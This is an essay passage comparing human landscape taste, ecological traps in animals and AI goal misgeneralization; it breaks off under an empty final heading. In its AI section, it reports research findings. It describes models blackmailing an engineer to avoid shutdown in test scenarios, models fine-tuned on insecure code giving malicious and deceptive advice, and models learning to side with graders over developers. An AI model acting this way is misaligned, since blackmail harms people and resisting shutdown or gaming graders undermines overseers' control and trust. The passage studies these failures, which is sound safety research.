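The Hubble Space Telescope's pictures of nebulae show places where no human ancestor lived. Astronomers make the pictures from the telescope's data by assigning colours, adjusting the contrast and composing the image, and they try to make the result attractive while keeping it scientifically valid, according to an American Institute of Physics summary of a book by the art historian Elizabeth Kessler. Kessler finds that Hubble pictures closely resemble nineteenth-century paintings and photographs of the American West. Some of those painters had travelled with geological surveys, and their pictures of canyons and cliffs showed Yellowstone to a public that mostly had no way of getting there, according to Atlas Obscura.

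A cloud of gas light years across offers no drinking water or shelter, so it is very unlike the places where our ancestors lived. If Kessler is right, an older taste in landscape has still carried over to it, in a form an art historian can recognize. But that taste is for towering rocks and stormy light, which educated Europeans had learned to admire only a few generations before the painters went west. The astronomers therefore seem to have extended a taste that people had learned from art.

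A learned taste can still be recognizable in a strange new setting, so in the other cases too, a recognizable taste is not evidence of inheritance. The Hubble pictures suggest that learned preferences can extend in an orderly way well beyond the examples they were learned from. They are weak evidence, though, because astronomers who had grown up with the older pictures could have deliberately imitated them. The resemblance to landscapes like Yellowstone is also easiest to see in the most dramatic images, and is absent from a graph of a star's spectrum.

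### Resemblance judged afterwards

As with the survey results, an evolutionary explanation is available for almost any of these tastes and for its opposite:

| Finding | An explanation | The opposite finding | An explanation for that |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer autumn scenes | Autumn brings the harvest | People prefer spring scenes | Spring brings fresh growth |
| A designer removes trees | People like prospect | A designer plants trees | People like refuge |
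| People admire mountains | Heights give a long view | People dread mountains | Heights are cold and have little food |
| People avoid deserts | Deserts lack water | People enjoy deserts | Nothing can hide there |

In the polls behind the first row, a third of Americans wanted autumn in a painting, against 26% for spring and 16% for summer. Dissanayake took the season in *America's Most Wanted* to be high summer or early autumn, and matched it with a finding that people like signs of harvest. If spring had won, the greenery hypothesis could have explained that result.

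Dutton's account of winding roads has the same weakness. He describes the longing people feel when they see a road disappear into a forest and reappear far up a valley, and he traces it to ancestors who followed paths and riverbanks over the horizon. Davies objects that small bands on foot, with no domestic animals, would hardly have left tracks visible from a distance. People also spread slowly, covering the direct route from Alaska to Peru at less than three kilometres a year if the usual dates are right. A painted road might be a modern version of a riverbank or something entirely new, depending on how loosely one describes the original taste.

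Adding culture to the theory makes it more realistic but no easier to test. *Landschap Philia* (2025) proposes that Western tastes in landscape have evolutionary, cultural, societal and individual influences. That is surely true, but a theory with all four can attribute the appeal of Brown's parks to evolution and Payne Knight's dislike of them to individual taste. A reviewer in Times Higher Education made a similar complaint about Orians's 2014 book, *Snakes, Sunrises, and Shakespeare*, saying that Orians suggests testable predictions about parks and trees but does not provide the data to support them.

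### A prediction made in advance

A result should count as "recognizable" if someone who knew the old taste, but not the result, could have picked it out from the alternatives. Public park design competitions offer a way to check this. Researchers could look for 20 competitions in which local residents voted on four designs for the same site. The sample would need to include places whose own gardens look nothing like English parkland, and voters who have seen little of it.

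Before looking at any votes, the researchers would publish a list of inherited cues, such as visible water, broad trees and half-open ground with cover at the edges. They would base the list on evidence other than parks. They would also have to say how much each cue counts and how many trees are too many. Judges who did not know the results would then use the list to pick a winner in each competition. Guessing would give five correct answers out of 20 on average, and ten or more only about 1.4% of the time.

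One list is not enough, because a design with a lake might win for several reasons. Each of the four outcomes implies a different favourite:

- If the old taste has transferred intact, residents should vote for the design that does them the most good, perhaps the one with shade and a safe route to school, however plain it looks.
- If it persists in a distorted form, they should vote for the old cues even where these bring no benefit, such as an ornamental lake in a town with piped water.
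- If it has stopped guiding behaviour, cost and parking should predict the votes, and the old cues should add nothing.
- If new learning has replaced it, they should vote for whatever most resembles the parks and pictures they grew up with.

A competition is informative only when these favourites are four different designs. For instance, a town with a long tradition of clipped hedges and straight canals might have to choose between a formal garden, a meadow with a lake and scattered trees, a shaded playground, and a cheap lawn with a car park. A vote for the meadow would be useful evidence there, because the researchers would have committed to that prediction before the votes were counted.

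## Animals whose habitats have changed

A vote for a meadow would show that residents like it, but not how that preference harms them. Ecologists can measure this harm in animals by recording which habitat an animal picks and then counting its surviving young. In short-lived species, they can also check whether the preference evolves.

### Traps and the good places animals pass over

In *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, Robertson and Hutto (2006) define an ecological trap as a habitat where an animal chooses to settle even though it would do better in another one available to it. Animals in a severe trap prefer the worse habitat, while those in an equal-preference trap can't tell the two apart and settle in both. Severe traps probably harm populations more, because they draw animals out of good habitat.

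A trap can form when a cue gets stronger but the habitat stays poor, as in the earlier worked example, where irrigation turned bad sites green. It can also form when the habitat gets worse but the cue stays the same. If foresters spray a wood with insecticide, the leaves remain green, but a bird that chose the wood for its leaves will find few insects. Both changes can happen at once.

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) points out that animals may also make the opposite mistake, underusing good habitat or avoiding safe places that look dangerous. Ecologists are less likely to notice this, because an empty field has no failed nests to count. The two mistakes often occur together, since an animal that prefers the worse of two habitats is also passing over the better one.

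### Insects that lay eggs on roads

Young mayflies live in water, so the adults have to find water to lay their eggs in. Water surfaces reflect horizontally polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly parallel to the ground, and the adults use this light to find water. Many dark, shiny artificial surfaces reflect it too. *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges* lists asphalt roads, solar panels, glass buildings, black plastic sheeting and gravestones as examples.

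Robertson and Hutto consider the insect experiments the strongest evidence for ecological traps. In field tests published in 1998, Kriska and colleagues found that some asphalt attracted mayflies much more than ponds or streams did. The mayflies laid their eggs on the road, and every egg died. Dragonflies similarly preferred the lakes of crude oil left by the Gulf War to nearby water, and they got stuck in the oil and died.

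Asphalt is a supernormal stimulus for mayflies, as very green lawns may be for people. Selection could shape the mayflies' response only over the degrees of polarization found in light reflected from ponds and streams. Within that range, heading for the most strongly polarized surface would have worked as well as following a rule with an upper limit. Nothing in the mayflies' past distinguished the two rules, just as nothing in training distinguished collecting keys from opening boxes.

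Mayflies' response to a surface closely follows the light it reflects. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* reports that on one bridge, mayflies laid most of their eggs directly under the lamps, where the polarized reflection was generally strongest. Solar panels allow a cleaner comparison, because engineers can change how a panel reflects light without making it any better for eggs. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports that a coating textured like rose petals made panels much less attractive to mayflies and horseflies. An earlier antireflective glass had deterred horseflies but attracted certain mayflies far more than smooth glass did, perhaps because it looked like calm water.

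### Birds that settle where fewer young survive

Traps for birds are usually less deadly, so ecologists have to compare many nests to find them. Indigo buntings, small North American songbirds, nest in shrubby clearings and favor forest edges. In *The effects of patch shape and connectivity on nest site selection*, Weldon studied them in clearings that foresters had cut for experiments in South Carolina. The clearings were equal in area, but some were rectangles and others had projecting wings that gave them 50% more edge.

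Older male indigo buntings, which usually get the territories they want, settled disproportionately in the winged clearings. But females in the rectangular clearings raised over 52% more fledglings than those in the winged ones. Predators caused most nest failures, and nests closest to the edge were at the greatest risk. Weldon suggests that buntings evolved in clearings made by natural disturbances such as fire, where predators may have been scarce. Edges made by people look similar but support many more predators. In *The effects of patch shape on indigo buntings*, the published version of the study, Weldon and Haddad (2005) call this the first experimental evidence that edges can act as traps.

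The same preference can be harmless elsewhere. In *Edge Effects and Ecological Traps*, Woodward, Fink and Thompson (2001) found that buntings in the Missouri Ozarks also preferred to nest near edges. Predators did not take more nests in the preferred places, so the edges were not traps.

The red-backed shrike is closer to the human case, because its preference may date from a habitat it left thousands of years ago. In north-western Europe it mostly breeds on farmland, but it has recently moved into clearings in spruce plantations. For *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* (2011), Hollander, Van Dyck and colleagues visited 118 sites in southern Belgium over three springs as the birds returned from Africa. On average, males settled in the clearings more than three days earlier than on farmland. The males in the clearings also had longer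 wings, which suggests they were older and perhaps dominant.

Shrikes bred more successfully on farmland than in plantation clearings. More of their nests succeeded there, broods were larger by about half a nestling, and the young were in better condition. Hollander and colleagues suggest that before there were farms, shrikes lived in forest openings made by storms and fires, and that plantation clearings have the same features that attracted them to those openings. If so, the clearings trigger an old habitat preference, much as parks do in people under the savanna hypothesis.

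Nobody knows which cues the shrikes use. The study also did not measure survival, so adults in the clearings might make up for their smaller broods by living longer. The researchers doubt that better survival among the young makes up the difference, because the nestlings in the clearings were in worse condition.

### An attempt to breed a preference

Field studies start with an existing preference. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) instead tried to create one in two-spotted spider mites, greenhouse pests that can produce a new generation in about two weeks. The mites came from a stock bred on tomato plants.

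The researchers kept 12 populations of mites. In each round, they placed 100 females from each population on a strip of inedible film where a tomato leaf met a cucumber leaf. The mites had 24 hours to walk onto either leaf and could move freely between them. In four populations, the researchers bred only the females that ended up on tomato, and in another four, only those on cucumber. In the remaining four, they selected the females on tomato in odd-numbered rounds and those on cucumber in even-numbered rounds, which worked against any consistent preference. All the selected mites then raised their young on tomato. The experiment ran for ten generations.

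Selection was about as strong as possible, because a mite that made the wrong choice left no descendants. But it had no clear effect on the preference. In all three groups, the mites tended to choose cucumber throughout the experiment.

At the start, female mites produced about as many young on cucumber as on tomato, so preferring cucumber did no harm. By the end, they did better on tomato, so the same preference put them at a disadvantage. All the mites in these tests had grown up on bean leaves, so the plant they were raised on could not explain the difference. Mortier and Bonte think that random genetic changes made the mites worse at living on cucumber, while selection kept them well adapted to tomato. But the starting comparison used the offspring of only eight females, so it could have missed a moderate difference that already existed.

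The trap formed because the mites' abilities changed while both plants stayed the same. People's abilities have changed too. For example, living by a river is less of an advantage to someone who can pipe water uphill.

The experiment is good evidence that a preference can outlast its usefulness, but it doesn't show how selection produces one. Mortier and Bonte suspect that the mites varied too little in their inherited preferences. Selection can only favour variants that exist, and small populations easily lose variants.

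### Which preferences lead out of a trap

Mortier and Bonte distinguish three ways of choosing a habitat:

| Kind of choice | What the animal prefers | What happens in a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Places with a particular cue, whatever its own experience | It keeps choosing badly until the preference evolves |
| Induced | Places like those it has already lived in, often where it grew up | The trap fades over generations if some animals reach better habitat |
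| Matching | Places where it finds that it does well | It avoids the trap, if it judges its prospects accurately |

The mites' choices were partly induced, since those raised on tomato chose tomato more often than those raised on cucumber did. But mites raised on tomato still tended to choose cucumber during the selection rounds, which suggests they also had an inherited preference. Matching is unlikely, because their choices did not change when their success changed. Testing mites raised on a third plant would have strengthened the case for an inherited preference.

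A small calculation shows how an induced preference can lead a population out of a trap. Suppose that animals raise two young each in good habitat and one in poor habitat, and that 90% of the young settle in the kind of habitat where they grew up. If a share p of the population lives in good habitat, the share in the next generation is

p′ = 0.1 + 0.8 × 2p / (1 + p)

The share in good habitat rises from 10% to 25%, 42%, 57%, 68% and 75% over five generations, and eventually levels off at about 82%. If an inherited preference instead led 90% of the young to poor habitat regardless of where they grew up, the share would stay at 10% until the preference evolved.

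Animals that grow up in poor habitat can also go on to choose similar habitat. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, cite common loons in Wisconsin, which choose lakes like the one where they hatched even when other lakes produce more and healthier chicks. In their simulations, a preference for habitat like the birthplace usually weakened the effect of traps on population growth, but sometimes strengthened it.

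Matching looks like the safest method, but it takes time and energy because an animal has to sample several places before it settles. The animal also needs some way to judge how well it would do in each. People do something similar when they compare rents, schools and hospitals before moving, and those who do it thoroughly may have little use for an inherited landscape preference.

### A preference that evolved too well

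One population of Edith's checkerspot, a North American butterfly, originally laid its eggs on a native plant. After cattle ranchers introduced a species of plantain, the butterflies gradually evolved a preference for laying on that instead. When ranching stopped, other plants took over the land, and the population went extinct even though its original host plant was still abundant. Singer and Parmesan studied the case, and *Plantago species are emerging model organisms for functional genomics and stress biology* summarizes it.

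According to *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, the butterflies breed only once a year, and a female's young can survive only if the plant she chooses stays edible for about a month. Selection had fitted her preference to past conditions that depended on ranching, so it could not account for the ranchers' later departure.

The mites' preference did not respond to selection, whereas the butterflies' preference responded but then could not change back in time. *Preference, performance, and chemical defense in an endangered butterfly* notes, however, that some butterflies adopt an introduced host plant successfully, while others lay eggs on one where few of their young survive.

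### Learning as a way out

An animal that breeds several times could learn from a bad year. Red-necked grebes, which are long-lived water birds, have that chance on the carp ponds of eastern Poland. Some ponds hold newly hatched carp, which are too small for adult grebes to eat in spring but grow into plentiful food for chicks. Others hold year-old carp, and adults eat the smallest of these when they arrive. By the time the chicks hatch, these carp are too big for them to swallow. The carp also compete with the chicks for insects, and many broods on these ponds starve.

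Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy*, compared where marked grebes bred in successive years. The birds moved to another pond in 33 of 40 cases after nesting on a bad one, but in only 12 of 53 after nesting on a good one. Of the 33 moves from bad ponds, 25 were to ponds that had been good the year before. The birds had often visited their future pond during or just after the previous breeding season, so they seem to have known what they were choosing.

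The fish farmers kept changing which ponds held which fish, and the share of ponds that switched from one year to the next ranged from 20% to 100%. If 20% switch, a grebe that moves to one of last year's good ponds has an 80% chance of finding it still good. If half switch, last year's quality does not predict this year's, and if all switch, the pond is certain to be bad. Many grebes that had learned from experience ended up in a trap again.

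The grebes' rule of staying after success and leaving after failure relies on good ponds usually staying good, which was probably true of natural lakes. Learning can therefore replace an outdated preference with a choice based on an outdated assumption, which makes it harder to treat relearning and the distortion of an old taste as separate outcomes.

Some animals can't learn to avoid a habitat where their young die. An adult mayfly lives too briefly to discover what happened to its eggs. Indigo buntings can nest again, but earlier research that Weldon cites found that neither males nor females moved away in response to failed nests.

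### Young fish that follow adults onto dead coral

Animals can also use one another as cues. In *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, Boström‐Einarsson, Bonin and colleagues (2025) studied a small damselfish on reefs in Papua New Guinea during an outbreak of coral-eating starfish. The fish normally inhabit live coral, and earlier studies found that they survive less well on dead coral.

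The researchers surveyed 379 coral colonies. Where less than half of the coral was dead, adult fish hardly ever lived on dead colonies. Where more than three-quarters was dead, the remaining live colonies were crowded, and adults occupied equal numbers of dead and live ones. Living on dead coral may have been a sensible way to avoid competition. But young fish also chose dead coral if adults were already there, even when live coral was nearby.

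In a separate experiment, 100 young fish each spent a night in an enclosure with two coral colonies. One was alive and held a large group of fish, while the other was either alive or dead and held only two. The more crowded the large group was, the more likely the young fish were to choose the other colony. A fitted model predicted that half would do so at 317 fish per square metre if the other colony was alive, and at 412 if it was dead. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't clearly show how much live coral mattered to them.

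A year later, there were 54% fewer adults on the reefs. Some may have moved elsewhere, and the researchers did not measure how well individual fish survived on each kind of coral. They say their results meet some but not all of the criteria for an ecological trap.

If the young fish are following adults, they are relying on a cue that used to reliably reflect what older fish knew. It misleads them now because the adults are there for a different reason. Something similar could happen when people copy a garden with a pond that its original owner needed but they don't.

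### How common traps are

The literature probably overstates the number of well-established ecological traps. Robertson and Hutto reviewed 45 papers that claimed to find a trap or that others had cited as evidence of one. They required evidence that animals preferred the worse habitat or liked both equally, that survival or reproduction differed between the habitats, and that the animals did worse in the one they chose. Only five papers met all three criteria, and two of those were unreplicated.

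Most papers failed because they had not properly measured preference. Eighteen relied on how many animals or nests a habitat contained. But a habitat may be crowded because stronger animals have driven weaker ones out of somewhere better, not because the animals mistakenly prefer it.

A study that failed the test may still have involved a trap, since many of the studies weren't designed to look for one and the measurements are difficult. Ten years later, Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, described traps of all kinds as increasingly common. But researchers tend to study places where they already suspect a problem, so we can't work out from the number of published traps what share of animals in altered habitats choose badly.

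A preference for a habitat that seems harmful may do no harm. In *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, Hale, Colombo and colleagues (2019) found that an Australian midge preferred to lay eggs in water from wetlands with more metal pollution, but its eggs and larvae survived there just as well. The midges partly avoided salty water but still laid some eggs in it, and fewer of their young survived there.

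Later papers can also misreport good evidence. The 2015 simulation paper by Hale and colleagues reverses the shrike result, reporting that the birds preferred farmland but bred better in forest.

### A familiar response with a different result

A mayfly laying eggs on a road behaves much as it would on a river, but loses every egg. The buntings in winged clearings lost about a third of their young, and the shrikes in plantations lost about half a nestling per brood. All three responses are easy to recognize, so we can infer little about how harmful a response will be from how recognizable it is. The harm depends on how much less reliably the cue predicts the benefit in the new setting.

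The mayflies show that a response can stay intact and still completely fail to achieve what selection favoured it for. This weakens Sotala's view that people would mostly be happy with an AI whose goals stayed as recognizable as human drives have.

Knowing which cue an animal uses makes some failures predictable. Someone who knew how mayflies find water could have guessed that solar panels would attract them, but probably not that one type of antireflective glass would attract some species even more.

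However, the animal cases can't show that old responses usually persist, because an ecological trap is identified by finding an old preference in a place where it does harm. If a population had lost its preference or learned a better one, ecologists would have no trap to report.

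## AI systems outside their training conditions

AI researchers choose what a system encounters in training and which behaviour earns reward, so they can change one feature, train another copy and compare the two. Nobody can run a similar experiment on mayflies, repeating their evolution beside asphalt roads to see whether they would end up with a better way of finding water.

### The coin at the end of the level

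In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

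In the training levels, the agents' behaviour was consistent with at least three goals: reaching the coin, reaching the wall behind it and moving right. To distinguish between the last two, the researchers let an agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour best.

The agent also had a critic, a second learned part that estimated how much reward to expect from each position. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The two parts had trained together on the same levels but learned different proxies. Someone predicting the agent's behaviour from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

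When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in new levels, and more variety increased this further. The levels with a randomly placed coin were the only ones in training where an agent could run right and miss the reward.

Training examples that break a misleading pattern don't always correct the learned goal quickly. In a maze game, researchers trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and these agents later went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese scattered over a small area near the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the area was quite large.

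In another maze, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When researchers then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour had been no better a guide than shape during training, so the preference must have come from how the network learns. An observer could not have inferred it from the mazes.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a game in which an agent learned something closer to a taste for refuge. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on games of 25 moves, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In games of 200 moves, this agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents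 trained on games of 100 moves had encountered periods without monsters during training and did not have this problem.

If Appleton is right about refuge, a person who feels uneasy in the middle of an empty lawn is in much the same position as the agent with too many shields. In both cases, the danger is gone partly because the learner succeeded. People drove large predators out of most of the places where they now live.

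Like the studies of ecological traps, these experiments can't be used to estimate how often learned goals go wrong, because the researchers designed most of the games to include a proxy that an AI system could easily learn in place of the intended goal.

### An attempt to solve CoinRun

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary agent in the same way and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin was placed randomly. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50% of levels, because the coin was often on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may simply have come from avoiding monsters and holes, rather than from seeking the coin.

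Armstrong and colleagues then tried an algorithm that searches for different explanations of the same rewards. Using images from 50 new levels, without reward labels, it produced two candidates for the true goal, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person picked the right candidate after looking at one typical image for each, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

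"Solving" overstates the result, since the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check. But the experiment is useful because it separates finding possible goals from choosing between them. The training data and some unlabelled images were enough to produce a list of goals, but the choice required one piece of information from a person who knew what the designers wanted.

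### Insecure code and unpopular tastes

More recent experiments use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train these models on a huge amount of text, then train them further on a smaller set of examples, a step called fine-tuning.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, it gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and sometimes praised the Nazis. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

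The code itself seems to have mattered less than what it implied about its writer. thezvi notes in *On Emergent Misalignment* that the misalignment did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models whose examples presented the insecure code as teaching material.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, offered an explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). A chatbot in effect plays the character of a helpful assistant. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very odd character, and hardly anyone like that appears in the text the model first learned from. Training can therefore fit the examples more easily by making the whole character malicious. Evans doesn't consider this a full explanation, but it is consistent with a finding in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models can learn the narrow bad habit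 alone, though the general version is measurably more stable and more efficient.

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether training a model on tastes alone could make it misaligned. Models that had become misaligned after training on medical disinformation, lies or cheating tended to name unpopular things when asked about art, music and atmospheres. To test the reverse, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on another model's answers to open questions about taste, each expressing an unpopular preference. None of the examples contained anything obviously harmful. After fine-tuning, an average of 15.9% of GPT-4.1's answers to the questions from the original emergent misalignment study were misaligned.

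Models trained on popular tastes gave notably fewer misaligned answers than models trained on unpopular tastes expressed just as strongly. The effect of unpopular tastes persisted when the answers were milder or included more explanation, and it also appeared in a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Woodruff concludes that the unpopularity of the preferences caused the misalignment. He may be right, but he chose the preferences partly because misaligned models had expressed them. They could have some other association with malicious characters, so unpopular tastes from an independent source would be a better test. One reader asked whether the model had become evil or had merely learned to give unpopular answers, which can include both false beliefs, such as a flat Earth, and unethical acts, such as selling fake designer handbags. Another reader suggested training a model on unpopular tastes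 expressed sheepishly, because someone who is embarrassed to name a terrible band probably just likes it, rather than wanting to provoke people as a smirk would suggest.

In Woodruff's experiment, a taste is a clue to what kind of character is speaking. Greenness plays a quite different role in choosing a habitat, so the result provides little evidence about whether landscape tastes are inherited. It does show that a learner can generalize from examples in a way that none of their writers had in mind.

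Evans's team also found that the effects of bad training can appear to have worn off when they haven't. They fine-tuned a model on recipes that were normal except that those with fish or seafood included something poisonous. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. A tester who never mentioned the sea would have missed the effect of the poisonous recipes.

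### Good behaviour that carried over

Developers would like good behaviour to carry over to new situations as readily as bad behaviour does. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic using fictional scenarios in which a model works on its own and has a chance to act unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Claude 4 models sometimes took these opportunities. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened mainly because nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of conversations, while the scenarios had them use software tools. Without relevant training, the models seem to have relied on what they had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

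The researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but its average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples, containing about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

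They then tried examples that looked much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as the 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of tests. The result depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude had rewritten each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

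In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test helped less than its test results suggested. The model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model for which Anthropic had used the newer methods.

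These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that makes the models, and no finite set of tests can rule out bad behaviour elsewhere. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training and reported the ones that carried over best. Lindsey also describes newer models as better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. If so, it will become harder to tell why a model behaved well.

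### Pleasing the grader

A model can also behave well because it has learned to do whatever earns a good grade. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). In training, reward-seeking can look exactly like the intended behaviour, just as running right looked like seeking the coin.

To tell them apart, the researchers took two copies of the same model and taught them opposite things about who wanted what. They did this by fine-tuning the copies on invented articles and textbooks. For example, one copy learned that its grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way of writing repeated operations in Python, while its developer preferred for-loops, a longer way. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote programs, and the researchers calculated

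grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the developer prefers them)

Suppose the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%. The gap would be 40 points, meaning the model tended to follow the grader. The gap would be −100 points for a model that always followed its developer and zero for one that ignored both. Because both copies learned about both styles, reading a lot about comprehensions should not by itself produce a gap.

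Højmark and colleagues applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Later copies tended to side more with the grader over users or developers. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the gap stayed small. In two further tests, learning that the grader rewarded honesty affected the late copy's honesty much more than the early copy's.

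To check the method, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that it had not absorbed the cheating as deeply. The method therefore seems to measure something real, but the o3 result comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on training details that differ between o3 and Olmo 3.

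More varied training may not fix this problem as it fixed the one in CoinRun. Running right failed in the few levels where the coin was not at the far right, but pleasing the grader never fails in training, because the grader provides the reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A made-up example shows how training in more environments could favor reward-seeking over a narrow habit. Suppose 100 rounds of training are split evenly among the environments, and a strategy's odds of being used grow by a factor of 1.1 each time it earns reward. The habit works in only one environment, while reward-seeking works in all of them but starts out 1,000 times less common. With two environments, the habit is reinforced in 50 rounds and reward-seeking in all 100. Reward-seeking gains on the habit by a factor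 of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, but is still rarer. With 20 environments, the habit is reinforced in only 5 rounds, so reward-seeking gains by a factor of 1.1⁹⁵, or about 8,600, and ends up much more common.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) develops a formal way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It similarly predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. More varied training would also favour an honest wish to do each task well, so variety alone does not determine which general strategy becomes most common.

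This complicates Anthropic's encouraging results. Kutasov and colleagues also found that more varied safety training helped, but a model could improve on the same tests by getting better at working out what graders reward. This is less of a concern for the advice and stories than for reinforcement learning, because the model learned from them by imitation, without a grader.

### Which of the four outcomes occurred

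The four possible fates of a landscape taste were that it transfers intact, persists in a distorted form, stops guiding behaviour or gives way to new learning. The experiments include at least one plausible case of each:

| What the system learned | New setting | What it did | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| To advise users on ethical dilemmas | It faces a dilemma itself | It rarely misbehaved | Transferred intact |
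| To reach a coin at the end of the level | The coin is elsewhere | It ran to the end | Distorted |
| To collect shields among monsters | The monsters are gone | It kept collecting shields | Distorted |
| To do tasks that a grader rewards | The grader and developer disagree | Later copies sided more with the grader | Distorted |
| To be harmless in conversation | It works alone with tools | It sometimes blackmailed people | Stopped guiding behaviour |
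| To be a helpful assistant | It has since trained on insecure code | It gave malicious answers | Replaced |

Emergent misalignment fits the four outcomes least well. Fine-tuning on insecure code did replace much of what the model had learned about being helpful, but what the model learned from that code also affected its behavior far beyond coding. None of the outcomes quite describes learning that carries over too widely.

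The blackmail case is uncertain too. The models may have kept an aversion to harm that was too weak to change what they did in those scenarios, and the researchers' explanation that the models fell back on earlier learning is a hypothesis. Even if that explanation is right, it would mean that the models failed to carry over the right goal, not that they had no goals.

### What the training data gave away

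The extra shields would have been the easiest of these failures to predict, because anyone who noticed that monsters were nearly always present in training could have asked what the agent would do without them. Moving the coin in CoinRun was an equally obvious test, but no one could tell from the training levels whether the agent would head for the coin, head for the wall or move right. Researchers had also described reward-seeking years before Højmark and colleagues measured it, but could not predict from those descriptions which models would do it.

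Emergent misalignment was much harder to foresee, and experts failed to predict it in a survey registered before the result was known. Researchers could make better predictions once they knew about the effect. Woodruff noticed that misaligned models had unpopular tastes, predicted that training on such tastes would cause misalignment, and was right. Most explanations of landscape taste lack this kind of advance prediction.

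Searching the training data afterwards doesn't always reveal what caused an unwanted trait. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, in a version of Google's Gemini fine-tuned on another model's answers. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed these traits, but deleting the questions and answers did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the data were responsible.

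In an even stranger case described by Evans, a model trained to prefer owls produced sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any with known associations with owls. A second model trained on the remaining numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect was strongest when both models had started as copies of the same model, so predicting it would have required knowing the models' history as well as the contents of the data.

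## How far natural selection resembles AI training

In the owl experiment, researchers chose the training data, yet the model learned a trait they had not put in that data. Human evolution is similar in that it gave people tastes nobody planned. It differs in that no developers guided natural selection, which acted on genes rather than directly on brains. Whether these differences matter depends on what the comparison is meant to show.

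### What each process changes

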